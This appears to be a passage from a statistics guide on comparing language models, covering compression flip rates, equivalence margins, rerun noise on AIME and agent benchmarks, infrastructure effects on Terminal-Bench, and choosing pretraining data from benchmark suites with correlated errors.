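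### What 1,707 published comparisons show

Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median net difference in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a 2023 model on MMLU's high-school geography questions, where compression changed 34 of the 198 answers from right to wrong and corrected 34 others.

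The fivefold ratio is partly due to small tests. When two models are equally good, the gap in their scores that arises by chance shrinks as the number of questions grows, while the flip rate stays the same. Most of the comparisons (1,311) each cover a single MMLU subject, and longer tests of the same models would probably have given a higher ratio.

For every comparison, Singh ran McNemar's test for a difference and an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

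| Result | 2023-era models | Newer vendor models |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, no significant difference | 60 (4%) | 50 (16%) |
| Significant difference, not equivalent | 363 (26%) | 16 (5%) |
| Both | 8 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| Neither | 967 (69%) | 240 (78%) |

The tests are therefore usually inconclusive. The newer models show fewer significant differences, but for most of them the individual tests are too small to establish equivalence.

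### The audit of 16 claims

Singh then looked for published statements that a compressed model is as good as its original, or negligibly worse. The search covered papers on compression methods, official pages for compressed models, and vendors' documentation and blogs. Singh found 17 claims, 16 of which met the audit's rules.

None of the 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. One vendor's documentation came closest to discussing a margin, with the remark that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". No source released question-by-question results for the tasks in its claim, though three did for other tasks.

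Singh could not assess five claims numerically. Four lacked basic information such as the original model's score, and the fifth was about the quality of image captions, which are not scored as right or wrong. For the other 11, Singh applied a 2-point margin and estimated the flip rate from similar comparisons, because no source reported one. Ten of these were tested on enough questions, even for a 1-point margin. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the popular compression method GPTQ, was tested on 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010, though a slightly lower flip rate would have removed the shortfall.

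The main problem in this sample was missing information rather than too few questions. Having enough questions only means an equivalence test would have been informative. Nobody outside these organizations can run that test without the question-level results, which Singh notes would fit in a file of a few megabytes.

The audit does not show that any of the claims is false, and several are very probably true. Sixteen sources are too few to estimate how common these omissions are elsewhere. Language-model agents extracted the claims, Singh resolved their disagreements, and no one else checked the work.

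Applying one margin to every source was a compromise, since none had adopted it. For ten days the published audit instead used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, and by that standard four claims were based on too few questions. Singh withdrew that analysis because the difference a source measured doesn't establish how large a difference is acceptable. The method would have applied a much stricter test to a source that happened to measure a tiny difference than to one that measured a large difference.

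### Choosing between two compression methods

GPTQ and AWQ, two of the most common methods for compressing a model, both use a calibration sample, a small set of ordinary text that guides how they round the model's weights. Singh compared them at 4 bits on four models, using MMLU and 1,000 questions from GSM8K. Singh gave both methods the same five calibration samples, each with 128 passages of web text.

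In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the calibration sample. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, GPTQ trailed AWQ by 4.7 points with one sample and led by 1.8 points with another. The standard error of each gap was about 0.4 points, so either result alone would have looked conclusive. The MMLU ranking also reversed for one other model, again with a significant gap in each direction. The other three reversals were on GSM8K, where the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.4 points, so noise from the questions is a more plausible explanation.

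A paired test on one compressed copy from each method would miss this variation and show only which copy was better. Averages over the five calibration samples were more stable, although five is a small number to judge that from.

The scoring software can matter even more. GSM8K's standard software offers two filters for finding the final answer in a model's response. Switching from the strict filter to the flexible one raised the uncompressed Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same output. The strict filter had rejected many correct answers because they had a dollar sign before the number. Singh tested this on only one small model, but the change in score was larger than any caused by compression in the study. A 2-point margin means little unless both models' scores come from identical settings.

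### Setting the margin

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Someone who chose between those margins after seeing the results could therefore decide whether all ten pairs counted as equivalent.

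*PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, added a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion, after its authors had seen the main results. All five differences tested were within the margin, but the paper labels the finding exploratory because nobody had established that 7 points was negligible.

The best grounds for a margin come from the people whom errors affect. In research on back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients start to say they feel slightly better instead of the same. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from industry. The benchmark's organizers consulted users and engineers, then set accuracy targets that systems had to meet when running standard models. For one image classifier, the target was 99% of the original score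 of 76.5%, which allowed a loss of about 0.8 percentage points. They considered it sensible to give up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost when identifying cat photos, but risky when detecting pedestrians.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to examine. This makes a weak study's limits visible, but it is a poor basis for replacing one model with another. A 198-question benchmark would get a wide margin just because it has few questions, which is no reason for customers to accept a larger loss.

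*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data support instead of choosing one. For the 8B Llama model, this would be about 0.35 points with 8-bit floating point and 1.1 points with the 8-bit cache. A hospital and a photo app company could then each compare the same figure with their own tolerance. Model developers benefit from a generous margin, so publishing this figure along with question-level results seems better than letting them decide what is negligible for everyone.

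### Gains that are too small to matter

Suppose a new version of a model gains 0.5 points on MMLU and the flip rate is 5%. The standard error is 0.19 points, so the gain is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.8%. The 90% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points. If the team had decided beforehand that only gains above 1 point would justify switching, the same data would show that the improvement is real but too small to switch. To show a gain of more than 1 point with a one-sided test, the new version would have to score at least 1.3 points higher than the old one.

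In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use such a threshold to classify model updates. An update counts as improved if it gains more than a stated tolerance, worsened if it loses more than that, and negligible otherwise. On two sets of factual questions with human-marked answers, the updates from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT and from ChatGPT to GPT-4 gained between 5.8 and 7.4 points. Both updates count as improved with a tolerance of 5 points and negligible with a tolerance of 10.

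A gain of half a percentage point can still be worth having. It would halve the errors of a model that is 99% accurate, but remove only one error in a hundred at 50% accuracy. The cost of switching matters too. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, counts a method as a gain if it is at most a set margin worse than another and uses fewer resources. It recommends a smaller margin where wrong actions are expensive.

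Small differences can also add up over successive updates. Given enough questions, ten updates that each lose half a point could all pass a "not worse" test with a 1-point margin and leave the model 5 points worse than the original. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal the decline.

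## Re-testing reported gains of reasoning models on AIME

In early 2025, many research groups were working on small reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and usually reported their gains on AIME'24, the 30 problems from the 2024 editions of an American mathematics competition. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested a number of these models under identical conditions. Many had been trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. For one popular base model, most of the gains from this training were too small to distinguish from noise. The models have at most 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, but small test sets are still common, especially in benchmarks for AI agents, and the usual remedy is still to run the test again.

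### Twenty runs of the same model

Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, an easier contest set with 40 problems. They call these figures standard deviations, but that can't be right for the largest ones. If AIME'24's 30 questions are answered independently, the standard deviation of a score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Most standard deviations on AIME'24 in the paper's later results are between 3 and 7 points, so the larger figures are probably differences in score between runs.

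Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) independently found much the same in *Evaluation is All You Need*. They ran a small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, 64 times on AIME'24. The company DeepSeek had trained this model on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Single runs scored from 20% to 43%, a difference of seven problems. The average was 31.2%, and a second set of 64 runs had the same average.

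### Which gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues then compared nine reinforcement-learning variants of R1-Distill-1.5B with the original. They ran every model ten times, using the same software and type of machine. The original scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and 22.3% on the 30 newer problems of AIME'25. The table shows each variant's gain in percentage points. The p-values are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and account only for variation between runs.

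| Variant | Gain on AIME'24 | p-value | Gain on AIME'25 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| L1-Max | −1.0 | 0.63 | −1.3 | 0.58 |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 0.94 | −1.0 | 0.64 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 0.38 | +0.4 | 0.87 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | 0.64 | +2.4 | 0.37 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 0.19 | +1.7 | 0.43 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 0.02 | +1.7 | 0.52 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 0.002 | +4.7 | 0.03 |
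| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 0.005 | +8.0 | 0.002 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks almost entirely disappear on re-testing. The L1 models learned to give shorter answers, so nobody would expect them to gain. After Holm's correction for nine tests, DeepScaleR's gains are statistically significant on both AIME'24 and AIME'25, while FastCuRL's are significant only on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues also identify DeepScaleR as the one robust improvement, and say that the gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL did not carry over significantly to AIME'25.

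That slightly understates FastCuRL's results. Its AIME'25 score is 3.3 points below DeepScaleR's, which is not a significant difference either (p = 0.08). On MATH-500 the two gained 3.0 and 2.9 points, and on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, FastCuRL gained more. DeepScaleR's own AIME'25 gain is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it is 4.4 points in a separate comparison in the same paper.

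The paper's opening figure overstates the case against the reported gains. It shows every improvement falling within the spread of the original model's individual runs. But an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so a real gain of 8 points can easily lie inside that spread.

The gains that most clearly failed to carry over from AIME'24 to AIME'25 were in models trained from a different starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24, more than six standard errors if only run-to-run noise counts, but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 and 0.1 on AIME'25. The 2025 problems were harder for these models, so a smaller gain in points would be expected, but LIMR's improvement in the odds of success on AIME'24 would still have added about 5 points on AIME'25.

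Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the training or its settings suited the older problems in particular. In support, they point to models trained on stronger models' worked solutions. One of these, OpenThinker, gained 18 points on AIME'24 and 19 on AIME'25 over its starting model, so gains can show up on the newer problems too. With only 30 problems a year, though, an unlucky set of questions could still explain any one model's result.

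### What reruns can't remove

At 30% accuracy, one run on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. Under the beta distribution of question difficulty described earlier, prediction noise and data noise each supply half of the variance:

data variance = prediction variance = p(1−p)/2

Each source of noise alone therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.105/30), or 5.9 points. Zhu and colleagues' results also imply a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.9 points. The total noise soon stops falling as more runs are added.

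| Runs averaged | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

When two models are compared, pairing their results by question cancels much of the data noise but not the prediction noise, which for the difference between them is 8.4 points with one run each and 2.6 points with ten. The remaining data noise depends on how unevenly the training helped across questions, which can't be determined from the average scores.

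If Wang's ratios of data noise to prediction noise, from about a sixth to a half, apply here, the remaining data noise in comparing DeepScaleR with its original model would be between 1.4 and 4.2 points. The gain of 8.3 points on AIME'24 would then be between 1.7 and 2.8 standard errors. Including AIME'25 raises the lower figure to 2.3, because data noise is smaller with 60 questions than with 30. DeepScaleR's gain is therefore probably real, although 2.3 standard errors would not be significant after correcting for nine variants.

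Reruns are enough if the claim is only about these particular questions, or if prediction noise is much the larger of the two. Otherwise the benchmark needs more questions. In fact, new questions are always at least as good as reruns for the same number of answers. With n questions, K answers to each, data variance D and prediction variance P, the variance of the average is

D/n + P/(nK)

The second term depends only on nK, the total number of answers, while the first shrinks only when n grows. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) pooled the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and took 16 answers to each. That makes 1,920 answers, as many as 64 runs on a single year's 30 problems, but with half the data noise. Reinforcement learning raised their model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. However, models may have seen old problems before. The researchers removed copies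 of the 2022 and 2023 problems from their reinforcement learning data.

### How many reruns to make

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a benchmark as small as AIME. Zhu and colleagues object to any fixed number and calculate the number needed from the standard deviation between runs. Estimating R1-Distill-1.5B's average score to within 1 point with 90% confidence takes 93 runs on AIME'24, but only 26 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions.

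Comparing two models takes more. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true gap, the number of runs per model for 80% power is

runs = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ²

The table applies this to typical standard deviations of 5.9, 3.1 and 1.5 points.

| True gap (points) | AIME, 30 questions | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 150 | 36 |
| 2 | 140 | 38 | 9 |
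| 5 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Ten runs per model on AIME can therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. All these numbers exclude data noise, so they are lower limits on the gap needed to support a claim about mathematics or programming in general.

The SWE-bench column comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which collected 60,000 attempts at the benchmark's tasks. The study combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a 2-point improvement measured from one run of each system could easily be due to chance.

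Setting the temperature to zero did not make runs repeatable. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), but one then searched a single file and broke the program, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Zero temperature also cut one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, which would be a large loss even if runs had become perfectly repeatable.

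Reruns also need different seeds. When Zhu and colleagues repeated runs with a fixed seed, the small model's average score did not change after the first run in 37 of 48 cases. Averaging 16 such runs would in effect give the result of one run, with a misleadingly small error bar.

### Five checkpoints on SWE-bench

Wang gives an example in which averaging was enough. Two versions of a coding model started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and were tested on SWE-bench Verified repeatedly as training continued. One version's score curve stayed above the other's throughout. Every point on both curves uses the same 500 tasks, so the curves can't show any data noise, however convincing the gap looks.

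An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the versions. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7 (p = 9%). When Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score rose to 3.5 (p = 0.05%).

That jump is about as large as theory predicts. Wang measured the data noise for this pair at 1/6 of the prediction noise. With the prediction noise set to 1, averaging five results lowers the total noise from √(1 + 1/36), or 1.01, to √(1/5 + 1/36), or 0.48. That 2.1-fold reduction would raise a z-score of 1.7 to 3.6.

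If the data noise had been as large as the prediction noise, the same averaging would have raised the z-score to only 2.2. Neighboring checkpoints are also slightly different models, so the result describes a stretch of training rather than a single model. It compares only one training run per method, so it doesn't show whether the better method would win again with a new training seed.

### Differences in setup

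More runs and more questions reduce chance errors, but not errors from testing two models in different ways. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a low limit on answer length cut models off mid-solution, and that omitting the prompt format a model had learned in training lowered its score. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points. Zhu and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between published versions of the AIME problems, which treat diagrams differently. On GPQA Diamond, models did better when the correct answer was always option A, mostly by more than 5 points. Some test software puts it there by default.

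The evidence on hardware is weaker. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. But if each figure is an average of ten runs, as in most of their experiments, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by about 4 points by chance alone. Zhu and colleagues, with 64 runs per setting, found changes of less than 2 points when they split a model across two processors instead of running it on one.

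Errors in setup usually favor the new method, because researchers take more care to get a good score from their own model than from the one they want to beat. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had reported scores for the starting models well below the official ones. In several cases, according to *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the trained model did worse than its starting model did when tested properly. (Prabhu also co-supervised the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so this is not an independent confirmation.)

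Averaging over benchmarks doesn't remove such a bias and can make it look like strong evidence. In the earlier example of twelve small leads that were significant together, giving one model a higher length limit on every benchmark might be enough to produce the leads. The p-value would still be correct, since the scores would really differ, but the length limit would have caused the difference.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

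Computing resources can also affect agents' scores, because agents install software, run programs and can run out of memory. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reported the results in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The benchmark has 89 tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The engineers ran the same Claude model and agent software on the same tasks under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

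| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. For one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages. With a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. The limit therefore affects both how high the scores are and which model looks better.

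Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Prediction noise in that difference is probably about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance, although scores rose steadily with memory.

The post advises skepticism toward leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the setups are known to match. That seems a sensible allowance for differences in setup, but sampling noise adds further uncertainty. For two models that score near 80% with one attempt at each of 89 tasks, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference between their scores.

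A flaw that affects every model alike distorts comparisons less. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, including tests that did not match the instructions. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). Comparing one agent's score on the old version with another's on the new one would still be meaningless. The makers of Terminal-Bench now require new runs whenever an update changes the tasks or the resources. For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to choose limits loose enough not to affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours.

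### Sixty-six tasks

Terminal-Bench has meanwhile shrunk from 74 tasks in version 3.0 to 66 in version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Each task is worth 1.5 points. If two models score near 50% with one attempt per task, one has to lead by 12 points for the difference to be significant.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* includes a leaderboard for the corrected set of 89 tasks. GPT-6 Astra is first with 87.4% and Claude Fable 5 is second with 83.8%, a gap of only about three tasks. The two entries use different agent software. With a third agent program, Claude Fable 5 scores 80.5%, which is 3.3 points below its second-place result. Part of that difference may be noise, but it is nearly as large as the gap between first and second place.

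Even benchmarks larger than AIME can lose tasks to practical problems. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full benchmark, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

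Wang considers why people accept such small sets for agents when they would not accept 66 multiple-choice questions. Agent tasks are hard to solve by guessing, so a success is informative, and if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample of one. But this reasoning holds only while success is extremely unlikely. Once models solve some of the tasks some of the time, their results vary as they would on any other test, so the usual standards apply. Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they should record more than a pass or a fail for each task, since an agent may work on one for hours.

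## Choosing pretraining data from scores on thirty benchmarks

Wang's comparison of two coding models used only one training run of each, so the winning method might not win again with a new random seed. Developers have the same problem when choosing pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns. They train a small model on each candidate dataset, compare the models on a suite of benchmarks and use the winning data for a much larger model. They want to know which dataset tends to produce better models. It matters little which small model is best, because nobody will use the small models for anything else.

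### Models and recipes

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure, or recipe, that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A claim that one model beats another has to be tested on enough questions, and a claim about the recipe also has to account for how much its models differ from run to run.

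Suppose a researcher trains s models from one recipe, tests them on the same n questions with one answer per question, and averages the scores. The variance of that average is

T/s + D/n + P/(sn)

T is the variance between runs in true accuracy, meaning accuracy over the whole population of questions. D is the variance in difficulty between questions, and P covers everything else that changes from run to run on a single question, including prediction noise. Adding questions shrinks the D and P terms, but only more training runs shrink the T term. If the true accuracy of a recipe's models has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between single runs of two equally good recipes has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A lead would have to be at least 1.4 points to be significant, even on an infinitely large benchmark.

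Training noise varies a lot between settings. In a comparison of data filters, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the average score on a benchmark suite had a standard deviation between training seeds of 0.03 to 0.56 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds and found that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when the order of the data stayed the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can be noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error on a 1,000-question test was 3.4 points either way, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. The project had previously reported differences smaller than that.

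An average over runs can also mislead. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, many times on the same 2,000 examples. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five failed, several with scores near chance. The mean falls between the two groups, where almost no run scored. Someone who will train the model once may care more about the failure rate than the mean.

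### Twenty-five recipes

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied which benchmarks are useful for choosing pretraining data. They scored existing models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. An earlier project had trained these models on 25 different datasets, at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters.

Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the recipe that won with small models also won with 1-billion-parameter models on the same benchmark. Decision accuracy is their term for the share of pairs in which it did, and guessing would give 50%.

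They then defined two quantities that might predict it:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints / average score

The signal is how far apart the final models from the different recipes score. The noise is how much one model's score varies between copies saved near the end of its training, when its true ability should hardly be changing. A benchmark is useful if the signal is large relative to the noise. CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA had more than twice the noise. With models of 150 million parameters, decision accuracy was 69% on CommonsenseQA and 89% on MMLU.

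Measuring noise across the checkpoints of one run takes less compute than training the model repeatedly. To test whether checkpoint noise can stand in for differences between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. This is good evidence that checkpoints can be used to identify the noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large. Averaging the checkpoints of one run also can't remove luck that affected the whole run.

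Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone each correlated only weakly with decision accuracy.

The ratio also varies within a benchmark. When the researchers ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio, using only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over using all 57, or about eight of the 300 pairs. That gain is probably slightly overstated, since they ranked the subjects using the same models. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate badly written questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labeling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance, and an overlap of ten or more would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time.

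Using more questions did not always improve decision accuracy. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. The largest benchmark in the study, with about 33,000 questions written by a language model, had the noisiest scores across checkpoints of the six benchmarks that the researchers tested at different sizes.

### The thirty-benchmark average

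With models of 60 million parameters, the ranking by the average of all 30 benchmarks agreed with its own later ranking on only 68.9% of pairs, compared with 92% for either HellaSwag or MMLU alone.

These figures use bits per byte instead of accuracy. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It changes smoothly as a model improves, so it can show progress in models that are too weak to get any answers right. On GSM8K, for example, switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0.

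The result looks quite different in the paper's other settings. The table compares the average with the 30 single benchmarks in each.

| Size of small models | Scoring | Decision accuracy of the average | Single benchmarks that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | Bits per byte | 68.9% | 25 of 30 |
| 60 million | Usual score, such as accuracy | 62.2% | 15 of 30 |
| 150 million | Bits per byte | 83.7% | 15 of 30 |
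| 150 million | Usual score, such as accuracy | 77.0% | 6 of 30 |

So the average was sometimes among the worst choices and sometimes among the best. Noise accounts for part of the problem. Averaging the last five checkpoints of both the small and large models raised the 68.9% to 71.3% and the 62.2% to 77.3%.

Each percentage also compares small and large models' rankings only on the same benchmark. HumanEval's 96% in bits per byte means that small and large models rank the recipes almost identically on HumanEval, not that the top-ranked recipe is the best one for a general-purpose model. If the dataset with the most computer code always scored highest on a benchmark, that benchmark could have a decision accuracy of 100% and still be a poor guide to choosing data for a medical assistant.

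### Why a wider average can be worse

Suppose recipe A truly leads recipe B by 2 points on one benchmark, where the noise in the gap is 0.5 points. A single comparison on that benchmark will almost always pick A. Now add a second benchmark, where A's true lead is 0.5 points and the noise is 3 points. The average lead is 1.25 points and its noise is √(0.5² + 3²)/2, or about 1.5 points. The average picks A only about 79% of the time, because equal weighting includes half of the second benchmark's noise but gains little from its signal.

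Real differences can also cancel in the average. If one dataset is better for programming and another for general knowledge, each may be clearly ahead on the benchmarks in its area while their overall averages are nearly equal. A little noise can then change which dataset ranks first.

Benchmarks also have different scales when scored in bits per byte. The errors that Heineman and colleagues report for a 13-billion-parameter model imply a score of about 4.4 on the reading test DROP and 0.7 on HellaSwag. A 1% change on DROP therefore moves a plain average nearly seven times as much as a 1% change on HellaSwag. Yet DROP's decision accuracy with the smallest models was only 57%, which may be one reason the average did so badly in that setting.

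Some of the evidence against averages may be an artifact. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a noise of 4.9% for the average of the knowledge benchmarks, about twice that of any single knowledge benchmark it lists, even though an average can't be noisier than its noisiest part. The paper also reports that five random checkpoints out of 30 gave a reasonable estimate of this noise 83% of the time. Five random checkpoints would miss any one particular checkpoint equally often, so a single faulty score probably caused most of the noise.

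*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language model, describes using the signal-to-noise ratio to decide which benchmarks to include in an average. The team dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They kept CRUXEval, which measures a useful skill, but reported it separately because it would have added too much noise to the average. That seems better than discarding every noisy test, which would leave the abilities that are hardest to measure untracked.

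### When benchmarks share an error

In the earlier example, a new model led by 1.5 points on each of twelve benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The combined z-score was 3.5, assuming the twelve errors were independent. That assumption is often reasonable for a claim about two particular models, because separate benchmarks have separate questions, but it may not be for a claim about training recipes, because one lucky training run can raise many scores at once.

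Let σ be the standard error on each of m benchmarks and r the correlation between the errors on any two. The sum of the errors has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent errors the second factor would be 1. The average is therefore only as precise as one over a smaller number of independent benchmarks:

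effective number = m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

This is the same correction as for clustered questions, with the whole suite of benchmarks as the cluster. For twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of benchmarks is 12/4.3, or 2.8. The standard error of the average gain rises from 0.43 to 0.90 points, so the z-score falls from 3.5 to 1.7 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.03% to almost 5%.

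| Correlation between errors | Effective number of benchmarks | z-score with 12 | Highest possible z-score with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3.5 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Adding more benchmarks can't solve the problem, as the last column shows. As m grows, the effective number of benchmarks approaches 1/r, which is 3.3 when the correlation r is 0.3. Even a thousand benchmarks with gains of 1.5 points each would not reach the usual threshold of 1.96. Wang suggests combining benchmarks with Stouffer's method, weighting each by its importance. That method also assumes independent errors, so it would overstate the evidence for a recipe in the same way.

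Correlation here means correlation between the errors in benchmark scores. The scores themselves can correlate even when the errors don't, because models with greater true ability tend to score higher on most benchmarks.

Few papers measure r, but the available evidence suggests that 0.3 is pessimistic for pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a training run three times with different data. Scores on single tasks moved by up to 1.7 points, but the ten-task average had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Independent errors of the sizes reported would give about 0.16, and a correlation of 0.3 would give about 0.27. Three runs can't rule out the larger figure, though, and all three shared the first 90% of their training, so the differences between them don't include any random variation from that part.

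*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) has three complete runs per recipe. The ordinary recipe's runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a suite of tasks, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. In the twelve-benchmark example, a correlation of 0.3 would mean all the gains share an error of about 0.8 points. If two recipes each varied as much as this one, comparing a single run of each would give a shared error of at most 0.36 points and a correlation of about 0.06. The z-score would then be about 2.7, still significant. The shared error could easily be larger after fine-tuning, where whole runs sometimes fail.

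### Is variation between seeds the right standard?

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, made one of the first large measurements of training noise in language models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. In their view, someone comparing two data mixes should look for a gain larger than the variation between seeds. They found that this variation was generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model, so using it as the threshold would let developers detect smaller gains.

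Wang objects that this leaves out data noise, because all ten models answer the same questions. On this view, the training seed is one more source of prediction noise, and measuring the variation between seeds doesn't replace the usual standard error.

Madaan and colleagues' measurements show that each side is right about some benchmarks. Their paper compares the standard deviation between seeds with the half-width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. The table converts the intervals to standard errors to make the two comparable. The last two columns show how far apart single runs of two recipes must be for a significant difference, counting only seed noise or only sampling noise. The sampling column uses Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. All figures are in percentage points.

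| Benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling standard error | Gap needed, seeds only | Gap needed, sampling only |
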